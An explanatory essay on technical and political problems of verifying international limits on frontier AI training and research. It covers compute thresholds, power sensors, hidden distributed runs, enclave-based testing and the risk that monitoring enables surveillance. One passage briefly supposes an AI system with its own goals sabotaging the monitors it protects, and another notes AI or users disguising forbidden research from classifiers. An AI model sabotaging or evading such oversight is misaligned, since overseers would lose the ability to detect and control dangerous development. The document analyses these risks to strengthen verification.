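Training size is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it took a smaller model and expanded its post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. A limit on training computing set between the two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch did not expect GPT-6 to continue this pattern, so large training runs probably still matter.

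Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which has helped produce reasoning models that use extra inference to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, about when companies adopted these methods, but the timing does not prove that the methods caused the speedup. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no speedup, perhaps because it allowed models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools.

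Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. A power sensor designed to recognize conventional training might therefore misjudge most of the chips involved.

Limits on the links between chips would have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, sending a 200-gigabyte update over a slow link took 65 minutes, far too long to repeat after every training step. But one group of chips could adjust the weights and send the other groups a copy once a day. Each copy would occupy the link for less than 5 percent of the day. The other groups would send back their attempts as text, which the link has to allow because customers need it too.

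If a dangerous model already exists, a limit on training comes too late. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but Barnett points out that a few chips can then run it. A government also couldn't prove that it had deleted the model, because training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what even small groups of chips were running. This would be easier if the model became dangerous only with enormous amounts of inference, because that would take a large cluster, which inspectors would probably already be monitoring.

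### Many sites and many kinds of chip

A state that wanted to hide a run on 100,000 H100s could divide it among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. They think a government determined to cheat could easily afford the run even if dividing it raised the cost by 30 percent.

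Spreading a run over declared sites is riskier for the cheat, because the sites have to exchange data through cables that inspectors may have tapped. But inspectors also have to count the work correctly across runs. Suppose a treaty caps each run at 10^24 operations, and 20 companies each declare a run of 9 × 10^23, which is within the limit. If the companies trained the same model in turn, it would receive 1.8 × 10^25 operations of training in total. Inspectors could detect this from a record of the weights that entered and left each run, but not from power meters.

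Barnett lists several responses to distributed training at hidden sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the number of chips they may contain, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. But smaller permitted clusters would mean more places to inspect, and a skilled operator could disguise the transfers.

Some monitoring tools would need changes to work on new chips. Karvonen and colleagues, Kimpson, and Gargiulo and Kulp all tested their methods on Nvidia chips, but Google's rival TPUs are spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. To monitor TPUs, engineers would have to collect new power recordings and add TPUs to the trusted cluster. A chip registry or a device that hashes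 network traffic would need fewer changes.

Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold in the same year, the power needed to train a model of a given ability falls 16-fold. A project that needs 32 megawatts today would need 2 megawatts a year later.

Governments must also decide which chips count as AI chips. The United States has already had to revise the definition in its export controls. If developers learned to pool gaming chips for large training runs, a registry of data center chips would miss the gaming chips. Monitoring people's own computers to find them would invade their owners' privacy. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably discover a very large pool.

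### Automated research inside companies

When AI systems do research, much of their work is inference. They read results, propose ideas and write code, much as they would for a customer. Even a monitor that correctly verified that a data center was doing no training would miss thousands of AI systems there designing a more dangerous successor. In that case, training would no longer be the main danger.

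The experiments that test researchers' ideas can also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Even the strict proposal to ban unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100s would allow such experiments.

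Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ideas are worth using. Inspectors are more likely to know about these bigger clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that inspectors review all training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might still discover a better algorithm, but it could not use the algorithm in a large declared run without risking exposure.

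Inspectors could also use classifiers to search AI systems' inputs and outputs for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding this category would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the scan covered every relevant chip would be much harder, and the AI or its user might disguise the work. Alternatively, chips could be locked to run only approved models, but similar locks on films and software have often failed, and nobody can yet reliably show that a model is incapable of AI research.

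Automation would also weaken the methods that rely on people, because a secret project would still need chips but would no longer need scarce experts who might talk. Finding hidden data centers would become more important just as better algorithms made them smaller. Inspectors would benefit in one way, though, because they could record everything a declared AI researcher did, which would be hard to justify with a human researcher.

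### General tools and tools tied to one rule

Some tools would be less affected by these changes because they do not depend on a particular rule. Baker and colleagues, for example, propose a general tool that would identify the model, data and code behind an operator's work. Inspectors could use it to calculate the size of a training run, test the model for dangerous abilities or check whether it contains a forbidden algorithm. It could also support limits on military models or requirements to share models with other countries.

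A rule-specific tool checks one claim, such as that a run stayed below 10^24 operations or that a set of chips did only inference. It can be simpler and reveal less. For example, a power sensor may be able to recognize training without anyone seeing the model. But the tool loses its value if the claim stops mattering. Among Amodo's example claims, "only inference" is already becoming a weaker sign of safety, while proof that a company's internal research uses a model that has passed certain tests would remain useful even if governments changed the tests.

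People who want to build early prefer general tools because they don't know what a treaty will say, but negotiators need a rule that both governments will interpret the same way. If a treaty bans "dangerous" models, inspectors could prove exactly which model a Chinese company is running, and American testers may still call it dangerous while Chinese testers disagree. A ban on models trained with more than 10^24 operations would leave much less to argue about, even though the number is a poor measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart chose training limits as an example partly because the science of testing models is too immature to support a rule about safety itself.

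Governments can combine the two by using general equipment to collect evidence and a separate program to apply the current rule. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose stores hashes of a data center's traffic without checking whether the work complied. If the parties later changed the rule, they could use the same hashes to check old work against it, provided the operator had kept the underlying data. A treaty should therefore specify how long operators must keep that data.

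### Whether highly capable AI would defeat verification

All these tools may fail if AI becomes much more capable. In an appendix to their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart think many of their proposals would probably fail once AI systems match human experts across many tasks.

Verification tools built now may not fit future AI development, partly because AI could let far more people mount a serious attack. Security planners treat an operation with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion as the most severe threat, and only a few governments can carry one out. With expert-level AI, such operations could become common, and a top-priority state operation might use 100,000 AI workers. Engineers can update software as attacks improve, but they cannot quickly replace security circuits in millions of chips.

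Technological progress could also undermine the assumptions behind the tools. Scher and Thiergart mention new ways to break encryption and to make advanced chips outside the factories that governments track. AI could help the defenders as well, but they would have to trust it, and an AI system with goals of its own might sabotage the monitors it was supposed to protect.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a world with superintelligent AI would need new mechanisms, and that trying to design them now is probably futile. For the period before then, they suggest building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think a few years of work could probably achieve this for the AI of 2024, but it might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

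This is a strong objection to relying on today's tools indefinitely, but a weaker one to using them to delay superintelligence, because the tools would not have to work against superintelligence if the treaty succeeded. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that governments could permanently prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They think verification should be used to oversee the most advanced AI while governments prepare defenses, before the same abilities become cheap and widespread.

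### Locking in the wrong target

An outdated tool could do more harm than no tool. Suppose two governments begin work on a meter for training size in early 2027 and finish in mid-2029. At the tenfold annual rate, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen about 300-fold by then. But both governments would have vetted the meter, inspectors would know how to use it, and companies would have planned around it. Negotiators in a hurry might build the treaty around it because no other tool was ready.

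Companies could then comply by focusing on reinforcement learning, distillation and better algorithms. Every year, inspectors would correctly report that nobody had broken the rule, and leaders might conclude that AI was under control. A government whose companies benefited from the outdated rule could refuse to change it. Without the meter, negotiators might have taken longer but chosen a better target.

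The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to help identify models that pose a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an argument that efficient open models have already made this threshold "structurally obsolete". Lowering it enough to cover dangerous small models would also disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

Modular design would reduce the risk of lock-in. If the sensor, the rule and the report are separate parts, governments can change the rule without replacing the sensor. Amodo also wants many teams to develop designs for checking different claims, so that negotiators don't depend on a single plan. But each extra design needs money and joint vetting, which will be hard to provide in a field with so few people.

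Governments can also write a treaty so that its limits can be revised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty whose members can change the limits after it takes effect. Baker and colleagues define their threshold by the number of chips and months of use, so the number of operations it corresponds to rises as chips improve. The threshold does not account for better algorithms, which let developers build equally dangerous AI with fewer chips.

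Any revision that needs both governments' consent can fail, so a treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year. The parties would have to choose the rate in advance and could easily get it wrong. If they lowered a limit of 10^26 threefold a year while algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the limit would be less than half what it should be by then and would ban some harmless work.

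Better measurements would reduce these errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding models that match earlier ones with less computing, and by tracking how much models improve for a fixed amount of computing. Inspectors could make the same estimates from companies' declarations, which would provide much of the information that outside researchers lack. Even so, Daley expects governments to argue over when a limit has become obsolete, and some will have political reasons to exaggerate the problem.

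Staff skills and test methods should stay useful longer than the devices or the limits. A team that has learned to disguise training runs can try the same disguises on a new chip, and a procedure for looking for hidden functions in one monitor will help with the next. Skills and methods also go out of date, but the team can update them without asking a foreign government for permission.

The parts of a verification tool that depend on a specific rule are often software, so engineers can leave most of them until governments are closer to choosing a rule. They have less freedom with features built into silicon, which take years to change. A circuit that records which code and model a chip has loaded is a safer choice than one that only counts operations toward a fixed limit.

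## How better verification capacity can make agreement harder

A chip that records which code and model it has loaded holds more of its owner's secrets than one that only counts operations. The tools most likely to stay useful may therefore be the ones a rival government has most reason to fear. Better tools could also give a treaty's opponents new arguments and officials new means of control. The case for building early depends on these harms not outweighing the benefits.

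### Daley's feedback loop

Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance and monitor each other's. He assumes both would benefit from warning of the other's runs, but argues that better monitoring could still make it harder for them to agree.

1. Each side gets better at analyzing data. The AI that spots a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.
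2. The inspected side expects this and supplies less data.
3. With less data, the other side is less sure that nobody is cheating.
4. Opponents of the treaty at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the inspected side more afraid of spying, and the loop starts again.

A series of compliance reports from a data center might show how often a lab runs experiments, and a log of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when a rival's next model is due. Governments can also store the records and analyze them again years later with better AI, so the inspected side has to guard against methods that nobody has invented yet.

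Whether the loop ends depends on how many new demands each demand for access causes. Suppose each one causes enough suspicion to produce r more. The total, including the first demand, is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. The dispute settles after two demands when r is 0.5 and after ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never settles.

Daley does not estimate how strong the effect would be, and nuclear history offers evidence both for and against it. Before 1963, better earthquake data led American negotiators to ask for fewer inspections. In the 1980s, however, the Reagan administration rejected a margin of error that Nixon and Ford had accepted. The effect is probably strongest when the people who set the standard of proof don't want the treaty.

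### Why AI is hard to inspect

Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman (Coe's coauthor) and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies in two ways. One is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The other is how widely armies and economies use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would also see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
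|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles in silos: rivals could agree on limits without inspections | Warships between the world wars: intelligence agencies could check the limits |
| Military use hard to recognize | Production of nuclear material: many states accepted close inspections | Spacecraft that might attack satellites: repeated talks failed |

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on missiles in 1979, but their three attempts between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. By then, armies and businesses relied on satellites for so many purposes that inspections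 would have exposed far more than weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe also differ from Coe and Vaynman on why missile talks failed in 1964 and succeeded later. They give less credit to better monitoring satellites and more to a change in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets.

They expect AI to resemble spacecraft, and think governments may do better to restrict how countries use AI than what AI they possess. But a government could then respond only after the damage was done. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about large AI data centers, because they are fairly visible.

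Verification tools could make forbidden computing easier to recognize, but they cannot stop AI from spreading through armies and economies. As it spreads, inspecting a data center will expose more sensitive information, so the tools will have to reveal less just to keep inspections from becoming more harmful to the country being inspected.

### Releasing only the answer

Engineers can try to stop the loop at its start by building tools that release only the answer inspectors need, a property Daley calls "filterability." The inspected side should be able to check what a device collected, kept and disclosed, without relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore any other information.

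Nuclear scientists have worked on an extreme version of this problem. Inspectors must be sure that a country has not dismantled a fake warhead and hidden the real one. But *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that inspectors must not learn which materials the warhead contains or how much of each, partly because many people think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing this information. More than 25 states are working together to develop tools for verifying disarmament, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). The information barriers that Britain and Norway studied could meet both needs, because they show only whether an object passed the test.

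Inspectors can learn a lot from a series of yes-or-no answers, even if each one reveals little. Suppose they may ask whether a training run used more than X operations, and may choose a new X each time. Each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. A treaty could prevent this by letting inspectors ask only about the agreed limit. But even a fixed question can reveal a pattern if it is asked repeatedly. A year of daily reports on whether a site was training a model would show the lab's training schedule.

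Designers therefore need to measure what a verification tool leaks over many answers. They could ask a test team to guess a secret, such as which of four designs a model uses. If the team is right 25 percent of the time without the tool's answers and 40 percent with them, the tool is leaking, and its designers can change it and test again.

Daley cites recent experiments on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The experiments are evidence that engineers can test for leakage and reduce it. But they do not show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile government, which could combine the answers from many tools with its own intelligence. Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable.

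In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tried a similar approach on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When outsiders test a company's model, the company can usually see their questions, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that these could leak into later training, even by accident. Outsiders could keep their questions private by running the model themselves, but companies almost never hand over a model's weights. AVERI and Google sent the encrypted questions and weights to an enclave, a protected computing environment that neither could see into. The test ran only after both had approved the code.

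Each side also had code it wanted to keep secret. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the design lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over the network. The other side can then approve the hidden code without being able to read it. The encryption should add less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

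The pilot fell short of the design. The checks did not cover some of Google's code, and the pilot relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. AVERI accepted this, but China would have little reason to accept it from an American company. The model also fit on a single chip. Harack expects new tools to make rules on AI credible without exposing anyone's secrets. The pilot supports this when both sides cooperate, but it did not test whether an enclave can resist a government that owns the machine and is trying to break in.

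### Doubt as a reason to refuse

Daley expects governments to argue over how large a hidden training run the monitors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon. Some objections will reveal real defects, but others will be attempts to block the treaty, presented as engineering requirements. Governments can use test results to support both kinds of objection, since testing turns vague worries about cheating into specific methods and error rates.

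Some opponents object to the treaty itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. A more accurate sensor would not change that potential, so any improvement in verification tools is unlikely to satisfy Dodge and Hochberg.

Supporters of verification can also do harm by promising too much. If engineers say a near-perfect monitor is three years away, a government that could have a workable deal now may decide to wait. The best reply is that a deal can deter cheating without near-certain detection, and governments can replace crude inspections with better tools later. Better tools also may not remove the main obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do.

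To make it harder for anyone to keep raising the standard, Daley wants both sides to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating the tests should cover. Testers would disclose their funding and margins of error, and independent teams would repeat the work. A government that later demanded more access would have to support that demand with test results.

The standard also has to cover false alarms. If monitors check 200 sites every month and wrongly flag 1 percent of honest results, they will raise about 24 false alarms a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that treating every fault as cheating would quickly destroy an agreement, but that a cheat could take advantage if alarms were habitually dismissed as faults. It recommends finding the common causes of false alarms before deployment and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more information, to establish whether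 an alarm was caused by an error or deliberate cheating.

Such steps are especially necessary when a privacy-preserving tool returns only a "fail", because inspectors cannot tell what went wrong. If a second check that reveals only slightly more cleared 95 percent of the false alarms, only about one a year would lead to a request for intrusive access.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government could use treaty equipment against its own citizens or companies. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might help inspectors question AI staff, but they warn that the technology could be abused. Police could use the same detectors for many purposes besides treaty inspections.

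Limits on research could intrude more on people's lives than limits on chips. AI research needs relatively few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests looking for other evidence, including scientific papers. It also proposes that world leaders declare participation in restricted research a serious offense, even for people following orders. These measures might expose a secret project, but a government could also use them to intimidate scientists whose work it dislikes.

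Baker and colleagues propose a high threshold for inspections, which would spare most universities and individuals. This is a good safeguard as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. Better algorithms will create pressure to lower the threshold, and each reduction will bring more people under surveillance. Legislatures could require a new vote before inspectors' powers expand, although a frightened legislature might approve almost any expansion.

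Companies could also turn monitoring to their own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that companies capture independent monitors when no government enforces the rules. He expects evaluators who earn much less than a company's staff to end up applying for jobs there, and those who earn as much to be paid by people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it audited.

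Independent funding would help. AVERI took no payment for the Google test and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage has suggested pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves. Stronger government enforcement would reduce the companies' influence but increase the risk of government abuse, so courts and legislatures would need to supervise whoever ran the monitors.

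### Research that helps cheats

Engineers who publish a monitor's weaknesses help people who want to fool it. Kimpson and colleagues, for instance, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, and a cheater could use their figures to plan a secret training run. Baker and colleagues left the unsolved problems with whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work off their published list, partly because their research was unclassified.

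Keeping flaws secret also causes problems, because outside experts cannot correct flaws they don't know about, and a government will not trust a device whose weaknesses only its rival understands. A cheating state that can afford a secret training program can probably find many of the flaws itself, so publishing them may help smugglers and small groups more than it helps such a state.

Engineers should publish a flaw after they fix it. For flaws they can't fix, Daley's proposal for sensitive tests is more suitable. A panel with security clearances, or one that both governments trust, would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. For a treaty, both governments would have to know about such a flaw, since otherwise the one that knew could exploit it, but each would then know how the other might cheat.

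### Preparation that looks hostile

A government that funds research into reading a rival's chips could be preparing for a treaty or for espionage, and the early work would look much the same. China's complaint about the H20 chip showed how quickly such suspicion can arise. The best ways to reduce it are joint development and designs like Cankaya's, which don't need a chip that both governments trust.

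Suspicion will be greatest if a monitor can also limit or disable chips, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related scheme in which a training run starts only after every required party has approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as two people must approve a nuclear launch.

Requiring more approvals makes a system harder to abuse but also more likely to block legitimate requests. If each of five parties independently approved 90 percent of legitimate requests, all five would approve only 59 percent of them (0.9^5). Requiring any three of the five would let through 99 percent, but three allies could then act against the other two.

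In a deal with only two parties, the accused government could veto its own punishment, so the off switch would be useless against a government that cheated. For a deal between the United States and China, it would be simpler to leave the switch out. If one side broke the rules, the other could suspend its own obligations.

### How much depends on design

The table separates the harms that governments and engineers could largely avoid from those that any useful verification capacity would bring.

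| Harm | Depends on how they build it | Comes with any capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed secrets | Collecting data that the treaty doesn't require | Rivals can combine even a yes-or-no answer with other intelligence |
| Rising standards of proof | Testing without an agreed standard | Opponents can object to any error rate above zero |
| Refusing a workable deal | Promising near-perfect tools | Something better may always be a few years away |
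| Surveillance and concentrated power | Broad scope, off switches, inspectors who depend on companies | Officials learn more about who is using large clusters |
| Help for cheats | Publishing flaws that nobody can fix | People who learn to catch cheats also learn how to cheat |
| Suspicion between rivals | Secret, one-sided development | Some of the skills are useful for espionage |

The harms in the last column could still make a political window less likely to open. In the earlier illustration, the tools cost $300 million, a deal that used them was worth $10 billion, and the chance of a window was 10 percent. Suppose governments could still make a cruder deal worth $4 billion without the tools. Not building the tools would then be worth $400 million on average. Building them would be worth more unless it cut the chance of a window below 7 percent (0.07 × $10 billion − $300 million = $400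 million). A jointly tested monitor with no off switch seems unlikely to lower the chance that much, but a secret American system that could disable Chinese chips might.
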